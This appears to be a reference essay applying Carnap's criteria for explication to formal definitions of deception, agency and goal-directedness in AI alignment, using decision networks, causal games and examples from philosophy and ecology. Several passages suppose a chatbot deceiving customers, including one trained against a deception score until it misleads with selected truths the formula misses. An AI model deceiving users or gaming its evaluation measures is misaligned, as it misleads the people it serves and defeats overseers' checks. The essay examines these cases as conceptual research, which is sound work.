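# Exactness and Fruitfulness in Formal Definitions of Deception, Agency and Goal-Directedness

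## Explication: replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Explication is the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced the term in a 1945 paper on probability and explained the method at length in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the vague concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Scientists had used the method long before Carnap named it. Physicists replaced warmth with temperature, for example, and zoologists redefined "fish".

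Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, propose exact replacements for deception, intention, agency and goal-directedness. These words come from talk about people and animals, and they leave many cases unclear when applied to software. A chatbot might give a customer a false answer because it repeats a common error from its training text, or because its training rewarded answers that please customers whether or not they are true. Everyday usage does not settle which of these counts as deception. A developer who wants to test for deception, or to prove that a training method avoids it, needs a definition that settles such cases. Most of the proposed definitions draw on causal models and decision theory. A formal definition is not automatically better than the word it replaces, but Carnap's account of what a good replacement must achieve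 provides a way to judge whether it is.

### From explicandum to explicatum

Before proposing a new concept, anyone giving an explication has to make clear which use of the old word is at issue and what the replacement is for. Examples and informal remarks have to do at this stage, since anyone who already had an exact definition would not need an explication. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, quotes two of Carnap's illustrations. By "salt" Carnap meant the stuff in the kitchen, not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts. By "true" he meant the word as people apply it to statements and reports, not as it occurs in "a true friend". Carnap complained that philosophers very often skip this step and start answering questions such as what causality or mind is without checking whether the question is clear enough to work on.

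Clarifying a vague concept sometimes reveals that one word covers two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, describes how he came to distinguish two senses in which evidence can confirm a hypothesis. In the first, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, P(H | E), is above some threshold. In the second, the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). If the threshold is 0.8 and new evidence lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, the hypothesis is confirmed in the first sense but not the second. The distinction matters because the philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that plausible assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd conclusion that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap traced the absurdity to mixing the two senses, since some of Hempel's assumptions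 concern passing the threshold and others concern the increase.

The explicator introduces the explicatum only after this, by stating rules for its use, often as a definition, within the system of concepts of some theory. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out, against many commentators, that Carnap did not require a formal language here; a zoologist can explicate in plain prose. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, adds that such a definition defines the explicatum and does not contain the explicandum. Because the definition is a stipulation, it cannot be false, but the explication can still fail. The explicator may have treated two explicanda as one, or the explicatum may differ from the old concept in ways that make it useless as a replacement.

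### The four criteria

Carnap set four requirements for an explicatum. Similarity means that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the explicandum, though Carnap allowed considerable differences between the two. Exactness means that its author states the rules for its use precisely and ties it to other scientific concepts. Fruitfulness means that it helps to state many general truths, which are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. This standard is demanding in fields with few laws. Simplicity means that it is no more complicated than the other three criteria require, so it mostly serves to break ties. All four are matters of degree, and an explicatum is adequate when it meets them well enough for its task. *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology* (De Benedetto, 2023) stresses that adequacy is relative to a task.

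The criteria can conflict, as Carnap's example of fish shows. In the everyday sense he had in mind, a fish was an animal that lives in water, so whales were fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with one that Carnap labelled *piscis*, which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life, and so excludes whales and seals. They could have stayed closer to ordinary speech by defining an exact concept that included whales. But animals that merely live in water have few other properties in common, while members of *piscis* share many, so zoologists can state more general truths about them. The zoologists therefore gave up some similarity to the everyday concept in exchange for fruitfulness. Österblom doubts that a concept that included whales could have been as exact as Carnap supposed, given all the animals that spend only part of their lives in the sea. If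 that is right, the zoologists also gained some exactness.

Carnap's other long example concerns heat, and he used it to distinguish three kinds of concept. The classificatory concept "warm" sorts things into classes, the comparative concept "warmer" ranks them without numbers, and the quantitative concept of temperature assigns them numbers. The thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature, and Carnap required no closer similarity than that. But someone who enters a moderately heated room from an overheated one, and later enters it again from the cold outside, will feel the room to be warmer the second time even if its temperature has not changed. People do not treat this as a flaw in the concept of temperature. They say they were mistaken about the room, and Carnap observed that the meaning of "warmer" has changed to fit the concept of temperature.

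Carnap thought that assigning numbers to a concept was not enough to make it worth having. Temperature is useful because it occurs in many important laws. He noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, then dropped it when they found no laws connecting it with other quantities. AI researchers run the same risk, since anyone can define an exact score for a language model. Their proposed measures of goal-directedness are quantitative, while their definitions of deception mostly sort cases into deceptive and not deceptive. Neither form guarantees that the concept will support any general conclusions.

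Readers of Carnap disagree about whether exactness or fruitfulness comes first. In 1963 he wrote that greater precision was the only essential requirement. Several recent commentators, including the philosopher James Justus, hold that exactness matters chiefly because it tends to make a concept fruitful. Österblom rejects the idea that exactness is merely a means to fruitfulness, both as a reading of Carnap and as advice. Whichever reading is right, in Carnap's own example from psychology, scientists discarded an exact concept because they found no laws that used it.

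### Satisfactory but not correct

Carnap denied that an explicatum could be correct. Finding the product of 3 and 5 is an exact problem, so an answer is right or wrong, but explication starts from an inexact concept, so the answer has nothing definite to match. It makes sense to ask instead whether a proposed explicatum is satisfactory for its purpose, or more satisfactory than a rival. Several may be equally satisfactory. For example, mathematicians have built the natural numbers out of sets in different ways, and Österblom, following Brun, notes that the results need not share a single set, although each is an acceptable replacement for the ordinary numbers. No explicatum is final, since later inquirers may find it too vague for their own purposes and explicate it again.

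Two research groups with different definitions of deception need not be contradicting each other, because one definition may suit a courtroom and the other a training run. For a given purpose, though, one definition may be better than another because it allows predictions or proofs that the other does not.

### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who studied ordinary language, thought explication was irrelevant to philosophical problems. In an essay for the Library of Living Philosophers' *Rudolf Carnap* (1963), he argued that these problems come from concepts people use perfectly well in daily life. For example, when the same object feels warm to one person and cold to another, we may wonder whether it is really neither. A thermometer reading does not solve this puzzle. Offering an exact scientific concept to someone puzzled in this way is, he wrote, "to change the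 subject". Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs about the mysteries of the human heart.

Carnap replied in the same volume that people with such puzzles often only believe that they know how to use their words. His example was Zeno's paradoxes of motion. A runner who must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end, seems never to arrive. Resolving the paradox takes a proof that infinitely many positive distances can have a finite sum, and everyday talk about motion does not contain that proof. Carnap compared natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, and explicata to special tools such as the microtome, which cuts tissue into slices thin enough for a microscope. On this analogy, using an explicatum in place of an everyday concept is no more an evasion than using a microtome in place of a pocketknife.

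Maher defends explication but finds this reply insufficient. Strawson's inquirer has a problem about the ordinary concept itself, whereas the bacteriologist's problem was not about the pocketknife. If she wants to know whether some evidence makes a hypothesis more probable in the ordinary sense, she cannot yet find out by calculating with a newly defined function.

Maher's own answer is to connect explicata to the ordinary concepts they replace. His method starts with a sentence S in ordinary words and uses explicata to write a counterpart, S′. Trying to write S′ often reveals that S was ambiguous or incomplete. If the explicata have matched the ordinary concepts well in other cases, a proof that S′ is false is some reason to think S is false too. A reader can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and check whether it still looks sound. Maher applied this method to the philosopher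 Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. Writing the counterpart showed that the claim was incomplete, because its truth depends on what else the inquirer already knows. Maher then proved the counterpart false for an inquirer with no background evidence, and argued that the proof makes intuitive sense in everyday terms.

On this account, every departure from ordinary usage has a disadvantage. Suppose a researcher proves that a system never deceives, under some technical definition of "deceive". The proof bears on everyday deception only to the extent that the definition has matched everyday judgements in other cases, and how much those judgements are worth as evidence is a further question. Carnap could reply that an explicatum replaces the old concept only in the contexts for which its author designed it, but a customer who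 reads that the system "does not deceive" will take the word in its everyday sense.

### The umbrella decision

The definitions proposed in alignment research share a few formal tools, which a small classroom problem can introduce. *Decision Networks* (Gao, 2021), a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, describes a person who decides each day whether to take an umbrella. The person does not know what the weather will be and sees only a forecast of sunny, cloudy or rainy, which is right more often than not.

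The diagram for this problem has four nodes: Weather, Forecast, Umbrella and Utility. An arrow runs from Weather to Forecast, because the forecast depends on the weather, and another from Forecast to Umbrella, because she knows the forecast when she decides. Weather and Umbrella both have arrows into Utility. Gao supplies these numbers:

| Weather | Probability | Forecast sunny | Forecast cloudy | Forecast rainy | Utility if she takes it | Utility if she leaves it |
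|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20 | 100 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 70 | 0 |

The last two columns are a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; here the situations are the three forecasts. To find what a policy π is worth on average, multiply along the arrows and add up over every combination of weather w, forecast f and action a:

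expected utility = sum of P(w) × P(f | w) × π(a | f) × U(w, a)

Taking the umbrella only when the forecast is cloudy yields 64.05, while taking it only when the forecast is rainy yields 77, the best of the eight deterministic policies.

So far the arrows could stand for mere correlations. A causal model is a graph of variables and their direct causes, with probabilities, that lets us work out what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Setting a variable this way, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, is called an intervention. For example, suppose someone breaks into the weather service and sets the forecast to rainy. Researchers write this intervention as do(Forecast = rainy). In the formula, the factor P(f | w) disappears and "rainy" replaces f. The factor P(w) stays the same because changing the forecast does not affect the weather.

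| | Probability of rain | Take it | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees a genuine rainy forecast | 0.72 | 56 | 28 |
| The prankster sets the forecast to rainy | 0.30 | 35 | 70 |

If she does not know about the prank, she keeps to her policy, carries the umbrella every day and averages 35 instead of 77. She would have averaged 70 by leaving it at home. *Decision Networks and VPI*, Russell and Song's slides for a Berkeley course, uses a slightly simpler version of the problem and gives the same 35 and 70 for a person who has seen no forecast. The figures match because a forecast that no longer depends on the weather carries no information about it.

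A causal influence diagram is a causal model in which the modeller marks some variables as decisions and some as utilities. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, Heckerman (2013) argued that ordinary influence diagrams represent cause inadequately, and introduced causal influence diagrams to partly fix this. Analysts had traditionally used influence diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead used causal influence diagrams to predict how a machine learning system will behave after it is trained to optimise an objective.

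In their structural version, all the randomness sits in background variables, and fixed functions determine everything else. This makes it possible to ask what would have happened on a single day if the forecast had been different. Suppose it rained after a sunny forecast and she got wet. If the forecast were changed to rainy and the background held fixed, her policy would have her take the umbrella. Everitt and colleagues use such comparisons to define the everyday phrase "responds to". A policy *responds to* a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision in at least one setting of the background. Her best policy responds to the forecast, but a policy of never taking an umbrella does not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses causal influence diagrams, with a more general intervention that replaces a variable's probabilities instead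 of fixing its value.

With several agents, the model becomes a game. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) defines a causal game as a causal graph in which each agent has its own decision and utility variables and tries to maximise the expected sum of its utilities. If all the randomness again comes from background variables, the game is a structural causal game. The umbrella problem becomes one if a shopkeeper who sells umbrellas issues the forecast and gets one unit of utility whenever she takes an umbrella. Under Gao's original forecast table, he gets an average of 0.25 units a day. If he announces rain every day and she keeps to her policy, he gets 1 unit a day and her average drops to 35, as it did with the prankster.

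Most people would say that the shopkeeper deceives her. They might be less sure about the three days in ten when it does rain and his forecast is true, or about a shopkeeper who announces rain every day out of habit and earns nothing by it. An exact definition has to decide these cases by some feature of the game, such as whether the forecast is false, whether he gains, whether she loses, or what she comes to believe. Defining agency and goal-directedness requires similar choices, and researchers have made them quite differently. Which of the resulting definitions improve on the everyday words?

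## Fruitfulness: what a definition makes possible

Carnap would have judged each definition mainly by what it helps people find out. A fruitful logical concept helps them prove theorems, and a fruitful empirical concept helps them state laws about what they observe. Deception is an empirical concept, because whether a chatbot deceives its customers is a question of fact about the chatbot. Agency and goal-directedness are empirical concepts too. Researchers who define deception or agency often offer theorems, but these may not be enough to show that their definitions are fruitful.

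### Theorems and laws

A definition of a logical concept can be fruitful solely through the theorems it lets us prove. Mathematicians had long relied on the idea of an effective procedure, a recipe that anyone could follow step by step without ingenuity. In 1936 Alan Turing replaced this with the idea of a procedure that an idealised machine can carry out by reading and writing symbols on a tape. He could then prove that no such procedure determines, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A proof of impossibility has to cover every possible procedure, and the everyday idea of a recipe is too vague for that.

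*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Turing's concept as a model explication and compares it with a more awkward case, feasible computation, which is computation that somebody could finish in practice. Under the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, a problem is feasible if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists have proved many theorems with this definition. But it also counts a program that needs n^100 steps as feasible, and on an input of only ten symbols that program would need 10^100 steps, more than any computer will ever take. The theorems remain true, but they do not settle the practical question of whether the program will finish.

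Deception is more like feasibility than like computability in this respect. In the umbrella problem, it follows arithmetically from Gao's numbers that the best policy is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, even if nobody has ever behaved that way. To predict what a particular student will do tomorrow, we must also assume that she maximises expected utility with those numbers, and only observing her can support that assumption. Similarly, we can apply a theorem about deceptive agents to a language model only once someone has shown that the model meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem is still useful because anyone who confirms those assumptions can derive all its consequences without further experiment.

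Theorems have also become much easier to produce. If AI systems can prove theorems about almost any definition, the number proved about a particular one is poor evidence of its worth. In *Explicational statistics*, the statistician Zhao (2026) argues that as AI takes over proving theorems and running analyses, connecting a vague idea from some field with an exact quantity becomes a more valuable part of research. Zhao calls this work explication, after Carnap. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Zhao cites, contrasts definitions that merely abbreviate with those that "make you think in new ways once you know them". His example is the derivative, without which many problems in mathematics could not arise.

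### Confirmation as a worked example

Carnap's most successful explication separated two senses of confirmation. Philosophers now say that evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if it leaves the probability of the hypothesis above some threshold, and incrementally if it raises that probability.

A simplified version of Hempel's argument that everything confirms everything shows what the distinction achieves. It uses two principles that sound like common sense. The first is that if a hypothesis implies we will observe something, observing it confirms the hypothesis. The second is that evidence confirming a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from it. If we toss a coin and roll a die, the hypothesis "heads and a six" implies heads, so seeing heads confirms the hypothesis. But "a six" also follows from the hypothesis, so seeing heads confirms that the die shows a six. The same two steps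 would make any statement confirm any other.

| Hypothesis | Probability before seeing the coin | Probability after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and a six | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| A six | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the incremental sense, the principle about observations holds, as the rise from 1/12 to 1/6 illustrates, but the principle about consequences fails, because the probability of a six has not changed. In the absolute sense, the principle about consequences holds, because a statement is always at least as probable as anything that implies it. The principle about observations fails, because seeing heads raises the probability of "heads and a six" only to 1/6, well below a threshold such as 0.8. The argument therefore works only if "confirms" changes its meaning halfway through.

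Carnap's definitions also have consequences beyond what they state. For example, evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence, because both are equivalent to P(H and E) > P(H) × P(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that several traditional patterns of scientific inference follow from the definitions, and that the definitions connect confirmation with the probability theory used in statistics and economics. Their exactness also made it possible to find that Carnap himself had mixed up the two senses of confirmation in parts of his 1950 book, a mistake he admitted in the preface to the 1962 second edition.

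Carnap treated confirmation as a logical relation between statements, so theorems were the right kind of result to ask for. To match his success, a definition of deception also has to lead to results about actual systems.

### Four tests

*Carnap on concept determination* (Justus 2011) proposes a broader standard for the empirical sciences. Justus notes that there may be no strict laws in biology or psychology, so a concept in those sciences should also get credit for making claims testable, for being measurable in the field, and for bringing theories together. The four tests below, which Carnap did not set out, adapt that proposal as this reference's working reading of fruitfulness.

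1. The definition leads to results that its authors did not build into it.
2. It connects the concept with an established theory.
3. It comes with a procedure for classifying or measuring new cases.
4. It supports better predictions than a simpler measure does.

People who propose a definition often start from desiderata, properties they decide in advance it should have. Suppose someone feels that a shopkeeper who announces rain every day out of habit, and gains nothing by it, does not deceive anyone. They therefore define deception to require that the deceiver gain. A theorem that unprofitable announcements are never deceptive would then only restate that requirement. Proving it may be a useful check that the symbols work as intended, but it is not a discovery. The logician Gottlob Frege, who taught Carnap at Jena, wanted definitions to draw boundary lines "not previously given at all".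 A proof that only one formula satisfies several desiderata comes closer to that, because nobody could have found the formula just by reading the desiderata.

Justus's main example, the stability of ecological communities, shows that a concept can be useful in theory but hard to measure. Many mathematical ecologists use Lyapunov stability. A community in equilibrium is stable in this sense if, however narrow a band we draw around the equilibrium, the community stays inside the band forever after any sufficiently small disturbance. This definition lets ecologists use the methods of dynamical systems theory. But it is nearly impossible to check in a real meadow, because ecologists rarely have an accurate model of the meadow, they cannot watch it forever, and new disturbances arrive before they have seen the effects of the old one.

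The ecologist David Tilman instead defined stability as the average total biomass of a community divided by its standard deviation over time. In a meadow with two grasses, each averaging 50 kilograms with a standard deviation of 10, the total averages 100 kilograms. If the grasses vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 14 and the stability is 7.1. If one grass tends to thrive when the other does badly, so that their covariance is −80, the standard deviation falls to about 6 and the stability rises to 15.8. Ecologists can calculate this from samples and then investigate what else is associated with it. But the measure isn't based on a theory of dynamics, and it leaves out how the community responds to a disturbance, which Justus thinks is essential to the idea of stability.

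Connecting a concept with a theory is useful when the theory's existing theorems or methods yield conclusions about the concept. Labelling an arrow "deceives" in a causal influence diagram is not enough to make theorems about causal models yield conclusions about deception. Justus wrote that the vague everyday concept of cause had no role in any reputable scientific theory of the time, but he mentioned Bayes nets, the graphs from which causal models developed, as one place where the concept had become exact enough to detect and measure. Measuring a concept also depends on being able to measure everything its definition mentions. If a definition of deception refers to what a system believes, nobody can apply it to a new chatbot without a way to find out what the chatbot believes.

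Comparing a new measure with a simpler one is the hardest test, and the one people most easily forget. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared trained professionals with simple formulas. In a typical one, counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students from a 45-minute interview, school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Without that comparison, the counsellors might have looked skilled. A new measure of goal-directedness that predicts how a robot will behave in an unfamiliar building needs the same kind of check, because the robot's average score in training might have predicted it just as well.

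### Six definitions of intelligence

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria to six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that researchers can use to compare people with AI systems. To judge fruitfulness, Chen asks whether researchers could test for intelligence under the definition at a reasonable cost, and whether those who do better on the test also tend to do better in similar situations outside it. These are only signs of fruitfulness, and Chen grants that only later science can show how many theories a concept will be useful in.

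| Intelligence as | Chen's view of its fruitfulness |
|---|---|
| An IQ score | High for people, doubtful for AI, which may have trained on similar questions |
| Solving complex problems | Weak, since examiners may not know the answers to the hardest problems |
| Maximising reward | Weak, since nobody can compare a person's rewards with a machine's |
| Adapting to environments | Limited, since nobody can test every environment |
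| Learning efficiently | Satisfactory |
| Predicting | High |

The IQ score has the best record, at least for people. Psychologists found that results on all the parts of intelligence tests, from school-type questions to social ones, correlate positively with each other, though nobody had designed the vocabulary tests to agree with the shape puzzles. IQ scores also correlate with academic achievement, and a meta-analysis that Chen cites found a correlation of 0.43 with performance on complex problems. These correlations were found in people. An AI system that does well on a vocabulary test may not do well on a shape puzzle, and developers can build a system specifically to solve IQ puzzles. A concept may therefore be fruitful in one population and useless in another under the same definition.

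Chen prefers to define intelligence by prediction, but finds this definition incomplete. If two people correctly predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, the definition counts them as equally intelligent. It also counts a weather forecasting system as intelligent. Chen therefore proposes that intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

The argument for prediction's high mark is weak. Chen argues that a system whose predictions are accurate in a test will usually be accurate in similar real situations. Yet when criticising the problem-solving definition, Chen imagines an AI that assesses loans. It does extremely well on Japanese men aged 25 to 40, who resemble its training data, but guesses almost at random about a 50-year-old American. That AI makes predictions, so its failure counts equally against the predictive definition. Adding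 the ability to benefit brings the definition closer to the ordinary meaning of intelligence. To show that it is also more fruitful, someone would need to measure this ability in a range of people and machines and find that it predicts their later performance better than, say, ordinary benchmark scores.

### Mathiness

Formal notation can also hide the fact that a paper has no result. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls this mathiness, a term from the economist Paul Romer. Romer complained of writers who mix words and symbols but leave "ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". A weak prose argument then seems more authoritative because of the equations around it, and vague definitions make faults in the equations hard to see.

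Lipton and Steinhardt, both machine learning researchers, include themselves among the offenders. Early in his PhD, Lipton was advised by an experienced colleague to add equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. Steinhardt admits that he discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains" in a paper whose learning algorithm had little to do with them. Their best-known example is the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks that worked very well in experiments. The paper also included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where any local minimum is a global one, although it was chiefly about problems without that property. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. This barely discouraged people from using Adam, which suggests that the theorem had contributed little.

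Definitions of psychological words carry an extra risk. Lipton and Steinhardt object that naming machine learning techniques "curiosity" and "fear" brings in everyday associations that nobody has argued for. Later researchers must either keep the misleading name or confuse their readers by changing it. Similarly, fairness research now uses "opportunity" and "discrimination" to mean simple statistics of a model's outputs, which may lead policymakers to think that fairness is easier to build in than it is.

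At its worst, a mathy definition fails all four tests. A paper might define the deceptiveness of a chatbot as D = I × F, where I is the strength of its intention to mislead and F is the falsity of the beliefs it causes, without giving a way to measure either. The formula implies that a chatbot with no intention to mislead has a deceptiveness of zero, but only because it multiplies I and F, and no existing theory explains why they should be multiplied rather than added. Nobody can calculate D for a new chatbot or find out whether D predicts customers' complaints better than a simple count of false answers. Because the formula is short and looks exact, a reader in a hurry could still mistake it for progress.

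### Definitions that are not meant to predict

Some researchers would reject these tests as too narrow. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that studies what agents, goals and optimisation are in general. The essay *Agent foundations* says this work fits neither the usual model of science, in which correct predictions support a theory, nor the usual model of mathematics, in which axioms and theorems need not match anything real. If that is right, a definition might be valuable for reasons other than those Carnap gave.

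Zhao gives a simple example of a definition that is useful for something other than prediction. Some researchers know the age of every American but have never heard of statistics. They don't need to infer anything from a sample, but they can understand very little from a list of hundreds of millions of numbers. An average would help them, if they thought of it. In 2016 they might plot the ages, notice two humps and invent the idea of a distribution with two peaks. By fitting two bell curves, they would find that the older group had an average age of about 64. They would then look up what happened around 1952 and discover the baby boom. Without the definition, they could not have asked what caused the second hump. The definition would have been a poor one if nothing in American history had corresponded to that hump.

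A related defence treats formal languages as cognitive tools. Following explicit rules keeps people from falling back on habit, which can improve their thinking even if the rules contain no new information. For example, a doctor who has just diagnosed a disease in one patient is more likely to diagnose it in the next, and radiologists who see the same chest X-ray on two occasions contradict themselves about a fifth of the time. A formula always gives the same answer for the same data. For alignment researchers, an exact definition of deception might at least stop them from calling a false answer deceptive one day and an honest mistake another, though a badly chosen definition would produce the same errors each time. The evidence that formulas help comes from studies like Meehl's, which compared people's predictions with those of formulas. If researchers who used a definition judged new cases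 no more accurately than researchers without it, that would count against its value as a tool.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, gave a different defence in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He wrote that a result excited MIRI's researchers to the extent that it brought "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 equals 0. In his view the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Today a student less clever than Georg Cantor can learn from Cantor's theory that adding eight members to an infinite set leaves its size unchanged, and that subtracting one infinite size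 from another has no single answer.

Soares thought alignment researchers were still in the position of the ten-year-old. Nobody worries that the chess computer Deep Blue will take over the world, and one reason seems to be that it does not reason about the real world. But Soares could not say exactly what that means. An ancient hunter-gatherer who believed the forest was full of spirits did reason about the real world, while a program with a perfect model of a chessboard does not.

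Deconfusion is a reasonable aim, but outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has achieved it. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding could do. Researchers who feel less confused may only have learned to use the same words. If people who had learned a definition kept having the same disputes, or disagreed about new cases as often as before, that would count against the definition.

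His historical examples are also less independent of Carnap's criterion than they seem. In one, Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few lines of mathematics. Maxwell's equations made the subject clearer, but they also predicted electromagnetic waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced in his laboratory in the late 1880s. Cantor's theory yielded theorems, so in both cases the clarity came with the kind of result Carnap asked for.

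### True Names

The alignment researcher John Wentworth sets a stricter standard in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He looks for what he calls the "True Name" of a thing, a mathematical formula that still captures it when someone optimises hard against the formula. Most measures fail under such optimisation, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. When a school rewards teachers for test results, for example, the results may improve while the pupils learn no more than before.

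His example is a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. An engineer could require zero correlation between the radio signal and the device's internal signal, but this exact requirement would not protect the secret. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the strength of the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can always tell whether the internal signal is 0. Mutual information measures how much one signal reveals about another, and here it is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58. It is zero only when the signals are independent, in which case no analysis of the radio signal can reveal anything about the internal one.

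One reader replied that nobody can confirm that the mutual information of two real signals is zero. If two unconnected coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, a calculation from those three tosses also gives 0.92 bits, although the coins share no information. Wentworth answered that a small error does little harm if it stays small everywhere. If a measure is always within 1 point of the true value, the option that scores best on it is at most 2 points worse than the best option, because the measure can overrate the first by at most 1 point and underrate the second by at most 1. Goodhart's law applies when a measure that was accurate in familiar cases becomes very inaccurate in unfamiliar ones, as correlation does.

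This answer covers small errors, but not leaks the engineer never thought of. Another reader pointed out that the device might also leak its secret through its vibrations. With the right formula, the engineer would know what to prove about each output, but the formula cannot supply a complete list of the outputs.

Wentworth's account of how to recognise a True Name is close to Carnap's account of fruitfulness. A natural philosopher in 1665 could have measured force by how far it stretched a spring, but Wentworth says a main reason to trust the modern concept of force is that it fits a very reliable experimental relationship, force = mass × acceleration. For mathematical concepts such as information, he relies mostly on proofs, ideally supported by experiments. The experimental relationship and the proofs correspond to Carnap's empirical laws and logical theorems. Wentworth adds that the relationship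 should survive deliberate attempts to break it.

That makes a proposed True Name of deception unusually easy to refute in principle. A developer could use the formula to score a chatbot's deception, train the chatbot until the score reached zero, and then have people check what customers came to believe. If the chatbot had learned to mislead customers with selected truths that the formula did not count, the formula would have been only a proxy, like the correlation in the radio example. Passing this test would be weaker evidence for the formula than failing it would be against, since a more capable chatbot might still find a way around the formula.

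## Similarity and exactness: what intuition and notation can show

Before a developer can train a chatbot against a formula for deception, the formula has to give the chatbot a score, and some exact-looking formulas give no score at all. Suppose someone proposes that A deceives B about a statement p if A intends B to believe p, p is false, and A does not believe p. In symbols:

Deceives(A, B, p) = Intends(A, Believes(B, p)) and not p and not Believes(A, p)

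The proposer leaves "Intends" and "Believes" undefined, but the definition is still sensible and often agrees with ordinary speech. For example, the umbrella seller deceives the student when he announces rain on a day he expects to be dry, so that she will believe him. He does not deceive her on the rainy days, because his forecast is true.

Most consequences of the definition are just its own conditions, such as that nobody can deceive anyone about a statement that is true or that they believe themselves. One consequence takes a further step of logic. Suppose a seller who has no idea what the weather will be tells one customer that it will rain and another that it will not, intending each to believe him. He deceives exactly one of them, because exactly one of the statements is false. This result is odd because he treated them alike, but a reader can find it in a few seconds.

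Adding axioms about the two operators allows longer proofs. For example, two axioms together imply that self-deception is impossible: people who do not believe a statement believe that they do not believe it, and nobody intends something they believe to be untrue. People who deceived themselves about p would intend to believe p while believing that they did not, which the second axiom forbids. But the conclusion comes from that axiom, not from the definition of deception, and the axiom is false because plenty of people intend to be fit while believing that they are unfit.

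The definition is even less help with a real system. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a battery lasts ten hours, when it lasts six. It gives an engineer the same answer in a test, but allows six hours when it plans the recharging of a warehouse full of these batteries. If its answers show what it believes, it has made an honest mistake, but if its plans do, it does not believe what it told the customer and may have deceived him. The formula gives no way to choose between these readings, and "Intends" raises the same difficulty. People who disagreed about whether the chatbot deceives will now disagree about whether it believes and intends.

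### Exact symbols without exact rules

Carnap required the rules for using a concept to be exact. The formula for deception has exact syntax, so anyone can check whether a string of its symbols is well formed and whether one string follows from another. But it has no exact rules for deciding when a particular chatbot falls under the concept.

A definition can also be precise and still be impossible to apply. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed such a definition of "goal-directed intelligence", based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A goal consists of a utility function and some starting beliefs about the environment. A policy scores at least g if, for some goal, every policy that does at least as well at achieving it is at least g bits more complex than the goal. If a goal takes 100 bits to describe and the simplest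 policy that does at least as well takes 250, the policy scores at least 150.

This definition has consequences that it doesn't state. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used this to show that calling something a utility maximiser doesn't rule out any behaviour. Under Kosoy's definition, such a goal earns almost no score, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing the policy itself. Kosoy also proved that when two policies get their scores from the same goal, the one with the higher score achieves more of it. Suppose the scores are 150 and 120, and the goal again takes 100 bits. Then some policy of fewer than 250 bits does at least as well as the lower scorer, but no policy that short does as well as the higher scorer, so the lower scorer must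 be worse.

However, nobody can use the definition to score a chatbot. Finding a short program proves that an object is simple, but proving that it has a high score requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for doing that. Xu and Rivera observe more generally, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are difficult to compute in real-world settings.

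Describing an experiment is one way to supply a rule of application. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores information about one. For example, an experimenter might move a robot's target and see whether the robot changes course.

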